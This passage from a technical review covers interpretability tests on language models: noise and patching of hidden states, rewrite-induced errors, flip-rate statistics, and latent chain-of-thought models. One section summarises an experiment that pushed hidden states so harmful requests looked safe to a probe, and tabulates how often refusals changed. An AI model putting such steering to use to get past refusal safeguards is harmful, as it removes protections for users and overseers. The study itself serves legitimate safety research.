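| First token of the new input | 0–14 | 53–100% |
| First token of the new input | 16 and later | 0–7% |

They then replaced many states at once, at layer 8. The prompt showed the model how to repeat a word, and the inserted states came from prompts about capital letters. The model switched to capitals in 94% of 50 trials when they replaced the states at all the output tokens of the examples (the "CAT" part), in none when they replaced those at the input tokens (the "cat" part), and in 96% when they replaced both. Replacing the output states was therefore enough to change the task, although testing the last token alone would have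 made the examples seem almost unimportant.

The 94% comes from an unusually favourable pair of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs, the average was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Tasks such as judging sentiment and finding opposites rarely transferred to any other task. The favourable pair also worked in 40–90% of trials in three other small models, but each model had only ten trials. Cheng and Zhang did not test models with more than about 3 billion parameters.

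The number of replaced tokens had a striking effect. These are averages over three favourable pairs:

| Output tokens replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the other task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Cheng and Zhang conclude that there is little redundancy and that every output token contributes necessary information. This doesn't fit well with their noise test, in which the last example token was not necessary. It seems more likely that the untouched tokens were enough to keep the original task going, since about nine states still indicated the old task when ten were replaced. But the new task may also need nearly all of its own states to take effect. Replacement cannot separate these explanations because it removes the old task and inserts the new one at the same time. Adding noise to increasingly large groups of output tokens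 would help separate them, since noise can damage the old task without supplying another.

### States that later tokens have already read

Noise at the first token of the new input was very damaging up to layer 14 but almost harmless from layer 16. Redundancy doesn't explain this difference. A more natural explanation is that the tokens after it had collected the first token's information by then, so the original state could change without affecting the answer.

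Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this more directly. At a chosen layer, they replaced the states of all earlier tokens with random vectors of the same length, kept the current token's state, and ran the later layers as usual. Three 32-layer models answered 194 questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" When the chosen layer was in roughly the top 30%, accuracy stayed at its normal level. At lower layers, accuracy fell almost to chance, usually with a sharp transition between the two.

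Every earlier token received a random vector, so the correct answers can't have come from a spare copy at another earlier token. The current token must already have held enough information to produce them.

Ben Artzy and Schwartz describe the tolerant region as the top 30–50% of the layers, but the 50% figure comes from a gentler intervention. They froze the earlier tokens' states at one layer, so later layers kept reading the same unfinished versions. On the capitals questions, models tolerated this in about the top half of the network.

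Replacing the state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from another prompt changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" in roughly the first two thirds of the network. In the top third, the model still answered "Rome". A researcher who tested only a late layer might wrongly conclude that the state at "Italy" was irrelevant to the answer.

The point at which earlier states stop mattering depends on the task and the model. In single-digit arithmetic, a mathematics model tolerated random vectors only in about the top 10% of its layers. When the answer was a passage in a supplied text, Llama2-7B recovered its normal accuracy if the replacement came after layers 25–27, but Mistral-7B and Yi-6B never fully recovered theirs. The layer's depth alone therefore can't show that a null result is due to timing. Repeating the noise test at earlier layers of the same token is a better check.

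### When information has several routes

Blocking later tokens' attention to a state is a more direct way to test whether they use it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) combined this with ablation and patching. They showed Gemma 3 27B a question with its own earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, such as "Almost certain", to describe its confidence. Their figures count any change in the phrase it chose, not flips between correct and incorrect answers.

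The important site was the line break just after the answer, around layer 25 of 62. Replacing its state with an average only partly disrupted the confidence reports, and the same ablation at the next token had no effect. In runs where averages had replaced the answer's tokens, restoring the clean state at the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the ablation had only a partial effect because other layers still contributed, or because the information also reached the end of the prompt by other routes.

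The blocking experiments support the second explanation. These are the shares of reports that changed when the researchers blocked attention in the full prompt:

| Blocked attention | Reports changed |
|---|---|
| From the last prompt token to the line break | No effect beyond the control |
| From every later token to the line break | 20% |
| From every later token to the last answer token | 50% |
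| The same, but with the line break still able to read the last answer token | 20% |

The full prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the end, and information from the line break can reach the end through some of them. Blocking only the direct route therefore changed nothing. In a much shorter prompt with few tokens in between, blocking that route changed up to about 21% of reports.

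The result for the reasoning model Magistral Small resembles an OR circuit. Restoring the state at the line break recovered much of the lost confidence, but ablating it had no more effect than ablating the next token. Probes predicted the model's confidence about as well from the end of its written reasoning as from the line break, so Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model can also take the information from the end of the reasoning. But probes can find information that a model doesn't use, so this explanation needs a further test. If each place backs up the other, ablating both together should disrupt the reports.

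### Disturbing several sites together

Testing every combination of sites quickly becomes impractical. The earlier sweep of 1,600 single sites took 1.6 million runs. Testing all 1,279,200 pairs would take about 1.3 billion runs, and all groups of three about 680 billion. Chen and colleagues therefore don't search through combinations. They use single disturbances and single restorations together, which roughly doubles the work.

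Another solution is to choose groups for a reason, such as all the tokens of a name at one layer or all the output tokens in a set of examples. The control should then be a group of the same size, because adding noise to more sites may flip more answers only because the model receives more noise. For example, independent noise vectors of equal length at 19 sites have a combined length about 4.4 times that of one vector.

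A group effect also doesn't show which sites cause it. If noise at 19 sites flips the answer, one site may account for the whole effect, two may back each other up, or all 19 may make small contributions. Testing each half of the group separately is quick, but it fails if two sites that back each other up end up in different halves, because noise in either half alone would then not flip the answer.

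Disturbing the whole group and restoring a single site in each run can reveal such backups. In the worked example without repair, restoring either A or B raises the margin from −2 to 1 and brings the answer back. For 19 sites, this takes 19 extra runs per noise draw, while testing all pairs takes 171.

Disturbing sites one at a time and restoring them one at a time can both miss every member of a group. Suppose the answer needs any two of three sites. Disturbing one site leaves two, so the answer doesn't flip. Restoring one site after disturbing all three leaves only one, so the answer doesn't return. Disturbing two sites together does flip the answer, which shows that they matter. Qin and colleagues found a more extreme case in Llama-3.2-3B, where the model collapsed only when they removed all four of the neurons they had identified.

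The order of testing can also determine which member is judged essential. Some automated searches permanently remove a part if its removal changes little. If such a search tests A first in an OR circuit, the output doesn't change, so the search removes A. Removing B then breaks the output, so the search keeps B as essential. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A.

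## Does a critical state stay critical in another prompt?

A state that is critical in one prompt is often not critical in another. Rewording a question or reordering its answer options can change which disturbances flip the answer. Some parts of a model do the same job in many prompts, but whether disturbing them flips the answer also depends on the margin and the rest of the prompt, which vary.

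*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that show examples of it. Some attention heads were active in both kinds of prompt and produced the same outputs, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found more variation within a single task. The circuits for sentences like the one about John and Mary clustered by sentence structure, and the heads received different signals in each cluster. The model reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. A head can therefore matter in two prompts but respond to different directions in each, so a perturbation that flips one answer may leave the other unchanged.

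### Predicting which rewrites cause errors

The most detailed evidence comes from *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, which used rewritten questions as the disturbance. It tested 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and six rewrites of each, such as one that adds irrelevant information. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 193 of their 2,394 rewrites wrong (8.1%). Gemma 4 31B answered 428 correctly but got 185 of their 2,568 rewrites wrong (7.2%).

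Few questions failed under every wording. Qwen failed 93 questions under at least one rewrite, but it answered 92 of them correctly under another rewrite.

The researchers predicted the errors from the margin on the original question, the size of the internal change that the rewrite caused, and the growth of this change over later layers. For Qwen, they measured the last two at the final prompt token:

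$$D = \left\|h^{(52)}_{\text{rewrite}} - h^{(52)}_{\text{clean}}\right\| \qquad\qquad G = \frac{\left\|h^{(54)}_{\text{rewrite}} - h^{(54)}_{\text{clean}}\right\|}{D}$$

They fitted a logistic regression to the three numbers and tested it on questions and types of rewrite that they had left out of the fitting. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance:

| Predictor | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
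|---|---|---|
| Margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| Margin, size and growth | 0.953 | 0.910 |
| First-order estimate at the middle layer | 0.683 | – |

The first-order estimate, which multiplied the internal change at the middle layer by the gradient of each margin there, predicted almost no errors. One likely reason is that the later layers shrink some changes and enlarge others, which a gradient at a single point doesn't capture well. The size of the change at the middle layer didn't predict errors either, with an AUROC of 0.462.

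Growth helps explain why one rewrite of a question fails and another doesn't. The original margin can't explain this because it is the same for both. When the researchers paired failed and successful rewrites of the same question, the failed one had the larger growth in 77.8% of pairs and the larger initial change in 68.0%.

The score of 0.953 is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose layers 52 to 54 using the same questions. On ReClor, a test of logical reading, the same formula scored 0.926 for Qwen, below the 0.956 that margin alone scored. It also predicted an error rate of 10.0% when the actual rate was 2.5%. A version that used the distances at the two layers instead of their ratio reached 0.978, but the researchers developed it after seeing the first result, and there were only 15 errors to predict.

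A rewrite could also cause an "error" by changing what the question means. In an AI-assisted check of 600 rewrites, all those of three of the six types failed a strict test of whether they kept the original meaning. But Qwen's error rate was 8.6% on the rewrites that passed and 7.4% on those that failed, so changed meanings probably don't explain most of the errors.

The measurements generalised better than any description of the wording did. On 241 new questions, the researchers used the risk score to search for dangerous rewrites without looking at the model's answers. Qwen got 20.0% of the rewrites in the final selection wrong, compared with 2.5% of low-risk rewrites. However, the researchers could not find a new type of wording that the dangerous rewrites shared.

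### Repairing the errors

The size and growth of the change don't measure its direction, so the researchers tested direction separately. For 72 of Qwen's errors, they moved the state at layer 54 halfway back to its value on the original question. This repaired 51.4% of the errors, while moving the state the same distance in a random direction repaired 2.8%.

In another test, they swapped part of the direction of the state's change between a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question, keeping the size and growth of the change the same. Using the direction from the successful rewrite repaired 33 of 44 errors (75%). Random directions that moved the state equally far repaired about 39%, so much of the benefit may have come from disrupting the harmful direction. Using the direction from the failed rewrite broke 34% of correct answers, while random directions broke about 1%.

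The researchers then looked for a single component that could repair errors in new questions. At the final prompt token, they took the difference $d$ between a component's output on the original question and on the rewrite. They added $d$ to the rewritten run, which should raise the margin, and subtracted it from the original run, which should lower it. The score averages the two effects:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{\text{repaired}} - m_{\text{rewrite}}) + (m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{damaged}})\right]$$

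The score for random directions of equal length was subtracted as a baseline. The first validation, on 244 rewrites, was negative. The average effects for the three types of rewrite were −0.07, 0.03 and 0.09, and all three intervals included zero. Only three of the rewrites had caused errors, and the edit repaired none of them.

The discovery data suggested that the averages were so small because opposite effects nearly cancelled. Adding $d$ pulls the component towards its output on the original question, which helps if the rewrite lowered the margin but hurts if it raised it. Among rewrites that the model still answered correctly, the average score for the attention output at layer 54 was +0.38 when the rewrite had lowered the margin and −0.40 when it had raised it.

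The researchers therefore changed the rule to select a component by its effect on errors alone, and fixed this rule before running the model on 250 new questions. Editing the attention output at layer 54 repaired 13 of 27 errors, whereas 108 random edits repaired none. This positive result applies only to rewrites that have already caused an error. Over all the rewrites, the average effect was still indistinguishable from zero.

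### The same rewrite under four answer orders

The repair direction might only have encoded the letter of the correct answer. In a small check, the researchers relabelled the options so that the correct letter changed from D to B, and the model still answered correctly. But when they applied the correction from the old labelling, the model answered D again.

They then ran the rewrites in four answer orders and recomputed $d$ for each order. As controls, they used directions from other questions, some with the same correct letter, and adjusted them to have the same length as $d$. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all four orders before the rewrite. This left 37 errors, from 32 rewrites of 23 questions:

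| Direction added | Errors repaired |
|---|---|
| The rewrite's own direction, in the current order | 16 of 37 |
| From another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 |
| From another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 |
| Random | 0 of 148 |

A shared answer letter explains little of the repair, since the rewrite's own direction worked 43% of the time and directions with the same answer letter worked 7% of the time. Each direction belongs to one question in one order, and the researchers did not test whether it works unchanged in another order.

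The errors depended heavily on the order. Of the 32 rewrites that failed, 28 failed in only one order, three in two, one in three, and none in all four. If the 37 errors had fallen at random among the 2,152 combinations of rewrite and order, about one rewrite would have failed more than once. Four did, so some rewrites are probably riskier than others. Still, a researcher who tested only one order would have missed most of these rewrites and might have called the ones that failed generally fragile. The selection of questions may exaggerate this pattern, because it removed those that the model already got wrong in some order, including one that caused 12 of the earlier 27 errors.

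The researchers don't conclude that all inputs share one direction of failure. They also don't claim to have a detector, since every repair requires the original question for comparison. Nor do they claim to explain the errors completely. Inserting the rewrite's final-token state into the original run did not fully reproduce the rewrite's effect. The rewrites changed the margin by 1.15 on average, and the inserted state's effect differed from the rewrite's by an average of 0.39. No type of rewrite had errors on 20 different questions, the minimum the researchers had set for firm interpretation.

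### Can one layer explain the errors in every model?

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed the names in grade-school maths problems or reformatted the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The rewrites broke a previously correct answer in 45.1% of pairs in Mistral-7B, 33.5% in Llama-3-8B and 28.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. For 60 broken answers per model, they then restored the clean states at the tokens that differed, one layer at a time. This repaired 43 answers in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen.

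Han and colleagues conclude that the errors are localised in Llama and spread out in the other two models, but their ablations make this less certain. In Llama, setting one layer's MLP output to zero repaired 46 of the 60 answers. Zeros contain nothing from the clean run, so Llama's wrong answers may just have been easy to change. In Qwen, zeroing an MLP repaired 29 answers, while patching in the clean states repaired none. This may indicate a problem with the patching, such as token positions that no longer match after a number is reformatted. Random replacements at the same tokens would help settle the question.

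### When a few questions account for all the flips

A moderate flip rate can come from the same few questions flipping repeatedly. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) pushed a hidden state at layer 18 of Qwen3-1.7B forward and backward, at several strengths, along a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers. Among 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the strongest push corrected the model's answers to 17%, both forward and backward.

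All the repairs across six settings came from 10 of the 30 questions. Five questions accounted for most of them, and one flipped at every setting. Kazei inspected these questions and found that the model had already been close to the correct answer. In some it had narrowly missed a famous fact, and in others it had learned the fact but hedged. The push displaced a weak wrong answer, apparently without adding any knowledge, and a push in the opposite direction could do the same.

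A flip rate of 17% therefore doesn't mean that each answer has a 17% chance of flipping. The answers to the other 20 questions never flipped, so the test gave no sign that the state at this site mattered for them.

### A changed opening can look like lost knowledge

When a model answers with a sentence rather than a single letter, noise can change the answer by changing how the sentence begins. Each word the model generates depends on the words before it, so a different opening can lead to a different ending even if the stored fact is intact.

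Kazei showed this with questions about recent events, which the model either answered wrongly or declined to answer. Refusals usually opened with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". For 30 questions with wrong answers, Kazei pushed the state at the last prompt token towards refusal by about the state's own length. The share of answers that opened with a typical refusal word rose from 10% to 97%, but only 30% of the complete answers were refusals, and the rest still named something. For example, when asked who directed *Emilia Pérez*, the model normally gave a wrong name, and after the push it began "As of 2024" and gave a different wrong name.

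As a control, Kazei left the hidden state unchanged and forced the model to begin its answer with "As". The model refused 37% of the questions, and it refused 27% when forced to begin with "No". With only 30 questions, both figures are compatible with the 30% from the push. Forcing the first word was therefore enough to reproduce the rise in refusals.

The results match because Kazei made the push after the last layer, where no attention remains, so it could affect only the choice of the first token. Any later difference had to come from the model reading that token. With noise at an earlier layer, later tokens can also attend to the disturbed state directly, so the forced-opening control may or may not match.

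The model's knowledge seemed to survive these pushes quite well. Under the strongest push, all its answers to 30 questions that it normally got right opened with a refusal word, yet 53% still contained the correct fact. A test that scored only correctness would have counted the other 47% as broken by this push, although the change was to the first word. When Kazei pushed refusals the other way, 77% became wrong answers, so suppressing the refusal did not reveal hidden knowledge.

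A noise test can include the same control in two parts:

1. Run the model without noise, but force it to begin with the first word of the noised answer. If the answer is now wrong, the opening alone can account for the flip.
2. Run the model with noise, but force the original first word. If the correct answer returns, the noise had not removed the model's ability to give it.

If the answer is still correct in the first run and still wrong in the second, the noise did more than change the opening. For longer openings, the researcher can force the model's first several words, stopping before the answer. A multiple-choice test scored on a single letter avoids the problem.

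### The same site can hurt early in training and help later

A result can also fail to carry over from one version of a model to another, even with identical prompts. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences like the John and Mary example, where the correct continuation is the name that appears only once. Early in training, Pythia models favor the repeated name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

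Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at one token with a random vector of the same length, in layers 3 to 5. They measured the average change in the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's logit:

| Disturbed token | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First mention of the repeated name | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| The correct name | −3.536 | −9.063 |
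| The token after the first mention | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The second mention was the only one where the effect of noise changed sign during training. Disturbing its state moved the average preference from −0.753 to +0.167 at step 2,000, early in training, and from +3.790 to −0.336 at the end. The model had little preference between the names after either disturbance, so at step 2,000 the noise removed information that was pushing the model towards the wrong name, rather than supplying the right one. Replacing the state with one from a matched sentence without the repetition had almost the same effect.

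This happens because the model learns to copy names before it learns to suppress the repeated one. In the finished model, one attention head lowers the repeated name's logit and gives 93% of its attention to the second mention. At step 2,000, the same head gave that mention less than 1%. When Dahiya and Blondin put the head's final weights into the early model, the model's average preference rose from −0.753 to +0.849.

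The reversal also appeared in larger Pythia models and in OLMo-1B, although replacing the state early in training helped OLMo only slightly (+0.045, against −5.137 at the end of training). A similar reversal occurred on prompts that ask for a later year. These experiments measured an average logit difference, so they don't show how many individual answers flipped. But they are a good reason to repeat a noise test after further training rather than assume the same sites are still critical.

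### What an average over prompts hides

An average effect near zero can mean that a disturbance does nothing, or that it helps some prompts and harms others. Such cancellation partly explains the negative validation in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compressed the weights of models that judge which of two answers is better. In one model, 119 of 2,985 decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

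A clearly positive average can hide opposite effects too. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to hidden states to encourage some behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that such vectors moved the model in the intended direction on average, but moved 29–43% of samples the opposite way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had earlier found datasets in which almost half the inputs moved the wrong way. Much of the variation came from how the prompt presented the answer options, which was unrelated to the behaviour.

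The same caution applies to maps of critical sites. For example, the peak for factual recall in causal tracing is an average over many facts. A site with a moderate average effect may matter a little in every prompt or a great deal in a few.

### Reporting flip rates for each question

A per-question report needs several noise draws for each question. If $K$ draws change the answer to question $q$ in $k_q$ cases, its observed flip rate is $\hat{f}_q = k_q/K$. These rates will vary even if all the questions are equally fragile, because $K$ is limited. With independent draws, their variance is

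$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{f}_q) = \mathrm{Var}(f_q) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_q(1-f_q)]}{K}$$

where $f_q$ is the true flip rate. The last term is the part due to luck. Suppose a test with 20 draws per question has an average flip rate of 10%. If every question had a true rate of 10%, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If a tenth of the questions always flipped and the rest never did, it would be 30 points.

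Alongside the average, the researcher can report the share of questions whose answer never flipped, the share whose answer flipped in most draws, and how many questions account for half of all flips.

A single noise draw does not reliably show which questions are fragile. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of Qwen3-0.6B and measured how often each question's answer changed when they reordered the options. The per-question rates from two noise draws of equal strength had a correlation of only 0.15. This noise was severe, reducing accuracy from 49% to 39% in one draw and 33% in the other, compared with 25% for guessing.

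Fragility carried over better when the model was less damaged. Storing the weights of the larger Qwen3-1.7B in 4 bits lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points, and the per-question rates before and after correlated at 0.64. The difference suggests that mild disturbances tend to flip the same near-ties, while strong ones create new weak points that vary from draw to draw. Noise on a hidden state may behave differently from noise on the weights, but researchers can easily check this by splitting each question's draws in half and correlating the flip rates of the two halves.

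### Comparing questions with equal margins

A site may seem critical for one kind of question only because those questions have smaller margins. Here is an invented test of the same site on two kinds of question:

| | Capital cities | Company founders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with a margin below 1 | 20% | 60% |
| Flip rate when the margin is below 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Flip rate when the margin is 1 or more | 2% | 2% |
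| Overall flip rate | 7.6% | 18.8% |

The overall rates suggest that the site matters more than twice as much for founders. At equal margins there is no difference.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* provides a template for this kind of report. It divides each model's correct answers into quarters by the gap in probability between the top two options, and gives a flip rate for each quarter. This works well within one set of questions, but the gaps in the lowest quarter may be larger for questions about capitals than for questions about founders. Comparisons between two kinds of question should therefore use the same cut-offs for both.

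Another option is to divide the margin by the standard deviation of the changes the disturbance causes. According to the formula for flip probability, this ratio alone determines the flip rate when there are two possible answers. Shewale and colleagues tested it in 30 combinations of model and compression method, and 89–100% of flips occurred where the ratio was below 2. For one method, 24.9% of decisions had a ratio below 2 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 7.0% in one with 8 billion. The small model was more fragile largely because more of its decisions had small margins relative to the disturbance.

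Matching prompts on the plain margin shows whether noise at the site has more influence in one kind of prompt than in another. Dividing the margin by the standard deviation removes that influence, so any remaining difference must come from something else, such as an unusual distribution of margin changes or a third answer that overtakes both.

The expected flip rate at each ratio should come from measurements where possible, because the formula can overestimate or underestimate it. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 of these combinations. But when Shewale and colleagues tested chat models that name the better answer, one model changed 37.6% of its decisions where the formula predicted 23.6%, and some flips occurred at ratios of 3 to 5, where the formula predicts almost none.

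## Which internal reasoning steps change the answer when disturbed?

In small models that reason in hidden states instead of text, the steps that change the answer most when disturbed are often in the middle of the sequence. Disturbing them affects answers to arithmetic questions more than answers to commonsense questions. These models are convenient for noise tests because they have few reasoning states, so a researcher can disturb each one in turn instead of searching thousands of sites.

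### How latent reasoning works

A model that writes out its reasoning converts its final hidden state into a token, then reads that token as its next input. The token carries only a small part of what was in the state. A latent reasoning model skips the token and passes on the vector itself:

$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the last-layer state at step $t$ and $e_{t+1}$ is the next input vector. The function $g$ either leaves the state unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a fixed number of steps, often six, the model switches to ordinary text and gives its answer.

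Coconut and CODI are two ways to train a model to reason in latent steps. Coconut replaces written reasoning steps with latent ones, a few at a time. CODI trains the model to answer correctly after its latent steps and to match the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning.

A latent reasoning model uses its last-layer state as the next input, so noise added after the last layer passes through the whole network at the next step. In a standard language model, such noise normally can't reach later tokens.

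### Setting one step to zero

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B. Each model answered 1,319 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. The researchers set each of the six latent states to zero in turn and compared the model's answers with its answers without the change.

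The share of answers that changed reached 10–20% or more in several models on GSM8K but mostly stayed below 10% on CommonsenseQA. The rate varied from step to step, often peaking in the middle. Coconut models generally had higher rates than CODI models built on the same base, and stronger base models had lower rates. With 1,319 questions, the margin of error on a 10% rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain differences of several points between steps.

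These flip rates count any changed answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another. This matters because small models get most GSM8K problems wrong. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) measured accuracies of 35.7% for a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut and 41.8% for one trained with CODI.

Suppose that zeroing a step changes 5% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones in two models. The flip rate would be 17% in the model with 40% accuracy but only 9% in the one with 80% accuracy. Stronger models may therefore have lower flip rates partly because they start with fewer wrong answers. Question format may also contribute to the gap between the two tasks, because a wrong answer to a maths problem can become any other number, while CommonsenseQA offers only five options.

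### Does noise pick out the same steps as zeroing?

In one CODI model, it mostly did. An appendix to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compares six interventions on the Llama version of CODI:

| Intervention | What remains of the original state |
|---|---|
| Set the state to zero | Nothing |
| Replace it with the average over all steps | Nothing specific to the question or step |
| Replace it with the average for that step | Nothing specific to the question |
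| Either average plus Gaussian noise (two versions) | The same as for that average |
| Add Gaussian noise to the state itself | The whole state, partly obscured |

Only the last row is a noise test in the sense used so far. The pattern across steps was similar for all six interventions, but weaker or noisier ones usually changed fewer answers. The noise had a fixed scale, and more noise might have changed as many answers as zeroing did, so a lower flip rate doesn't show that noise is inherently less disruptive.

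The researchers chose zeroing for their main experiments because it needs no random draws or scale tuning. They also argue that its strength doesn't depend on the length of a model's hidden states. This is true only of its strength relative to that length, since zeroing moves every state by its full length. They acknowledge that a zero vector may be off-distribution.

### How a disturbance travels between steps

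The same study measured how much zeroing one step changed the answer probabilities the model would give at each later step. In models that wrote their reasoning, at least 60% of the total influence on GSM8K was between neighbouring steps. In latent reasoning models, much more of the influence skipped over steps. In Coconut models, early steps often affected the last step directly.

A null result at one step is harder to interpret when information can bypass that step. For example, if information from step 1 can reach step 6 without passing through step 3, the answer may stay the same without step 3 even though step 3 normally contributes to it.

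The researchers also stopped the models early and asked for an answer after each step. They counted a question as solved from the first step that gave the correct answer, even if a later step gave a wrong one, so the number of solved questions could never fall. On CommonsenseQA, the models solved most of the questions they could solve within the first few steps, while on GSM8K the number often kept rising until step 6. This count measures when a correct answer first becomes available, whereas the flip rate measures whether the final answer still depends on a particular step.

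### Are latent steps just placeholders?

Some researchers interpret resistance to disturbance as a sign that latent steps do no reasoning. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, describe Coconut's latent steps as uninterpretable placeholders. They gave models harmful requests and pushed hidden states in a direction that made the requests look safe to a probe. A push succeeded if another language model judged that the output had changed as intended:

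| Model | Push on written reasoning | Push on latent steps | Push on all generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% | 9.4% |

The comparison is not very fair to latent steps. The models had five latent vectors, while up to five written steps contain many tokens, so the push on written reasoning disturbed far more states. The outcome, whether the model refuses a harmful request, was also unrelated to reasoning. A latent step could hold an intermediate result in a calculation without affecting refusal.

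In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues swapped reasoning between 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4% and changed 52.8% of answers. Swapping latent steps barely affected accuracy, which went from 60.9% to 61.0%, but still changed 17.9% of answers.

The swap therefore corrected almost exactly as many answers as it made wrong. This is good evidence that the latent steps contained little that helped the model with the particular question, but weaker evidence that they had no effect, since about 179 answers changed. Some of these changes may have come from scoring, because the Coconut model's output often didn't follow the answer format and another language model had to match it to an option. The researchers had trained the model's latent reasoning on logic puzzles, so it may have been little help on general-knowledge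 questions.

They also argue that Coconut encourages models to take shortcuts. In one experiment, they trained a model on questions that each came with a passage about the correct answer, then tested it with passages about wrong answers. The share of errors caused by these passages was about 20% after the first round of training, when the model still wrote its reasoning, and almost 100% from the second round on, when latent steps began to replace it. But a second round of training on the same misleading data might have had this effect alone. The right control would be a model that kept writing its reasoning in every round.

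### Noise can be harmless where removal is not

Aswal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against treating resistance to noise as a sign that a latent step is a placeholder. They trained GPT-2 models on GSM8K and on logic puzzles that require following a chain of relations, then removed all the latent steps at test time. One control replaced the latent steps with learned "pause" tokens and had no feedback. The other was a Coconut model that took 30% of its training from other stages of the curriculum.

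| Model | Puzzles, normal | Puzzles, steps removed | Maths, normal | Maths, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

On maths, removing the steps from the ordinary Coconut model made 391 correct answers wrong and corrected 21 wrong ones. Yet accuracy held up on both tasks when Aswal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the latent states of their GPT-2 models. They made the noise at each step as long as the distance between that step's average state and the average over all steps. Their variance figures imply that, for the Coconut model on maths, this was about half a state's typical distance from the overall average.

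A researcher who had run only the noise test might have called these steps placeholders, although the model could solve few of the problems without them. The answer could survive the noise because the model doesn't use the state, or because the model can still read the useful part of it.

The mixed-curriculum model's accuracy gain is surprising. It may have occurred because mixed training preserved the model's ability to write out its reasoning when the latent steps are missing. Without those steps, the model scores 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a model trained only to write out its reasoning.

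### Telling a placeholder from a backup

An answer that survives removal of the latent steps is stronger evidence that they are placeholders than one that survives noise, but redundancy can also explain it. On the logic puzzles, the latent steps might contain the answer while the model also works it out directly from the prompt. Restoration can help separate these explanations, because if the latent steps are a sufficient backup, restoring them in a run with a different question's prompt should bring back the original answer.

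Aswal and colleagues ran this test and measured how far each restoration moved the output probabilities back towards the clean run. These shares, calculated from their average KL divergences, are for the GPT-2 Coconut model:

| Restored states | Puzzles | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt | 90% | 52% |
| All latent steps | 7% | 69% |
| The best single latent step | 7% | 40% |

On the puzzles, removing the latent steps did not matter, and restoring them did not help much. The placeholder reading explains this better than redundancy does, at least for this model. On maths, restoring all the latent steps together recovered more than restoring the whole prompt did, so the steps carried information about the problem.

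When the six steps were restored one at a time on maths, the shares recovered add up to about 180%, far more than the 69% recovered by restoring them all together. Several steps may hold the same information, or a clean early step may lead the model to compute cleaner later ones. The first three steps each recovered 38–40%, while the sixth recovered 7%. In the zeroing experiment, the effect peaked at the middle steps instead, but that experiment measured the effect of removing a step, not restoring it.

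A step can also be necessary without being sufficient. In the Llama version of the Coconut model, removing the latent steps cut maths accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%, but restoring them all recovered only about 20% of the output.

### Can a placeholder still affect the answer?

A more direct way to test whether latent steps carry information is to change the question and check whether the steps change too. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* did this with models that reason about images and found that even dramatic changes to the input barely altered the latent states. States that are nearly the same for every input probably carry little information about any particular input.

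Such states can still be useful. In the mixed-curriculum GPT-2 model, differences between steps explained 99.1% of the variance in the latent states on the puzzles, and differences between questions explained only 0.4%. But removing the steps made 32 correct answers wrong and 11 wrong answers correct. The small variation between questions may matter, or the model may need the extra positions for computation, whatever vectors it receives there. Results with pause tokens support the second explanation. Their input vectors are the same for every question, but removing the tokens from the Llama version reduced its accuracy on maths from 26.8% to 3.9%.

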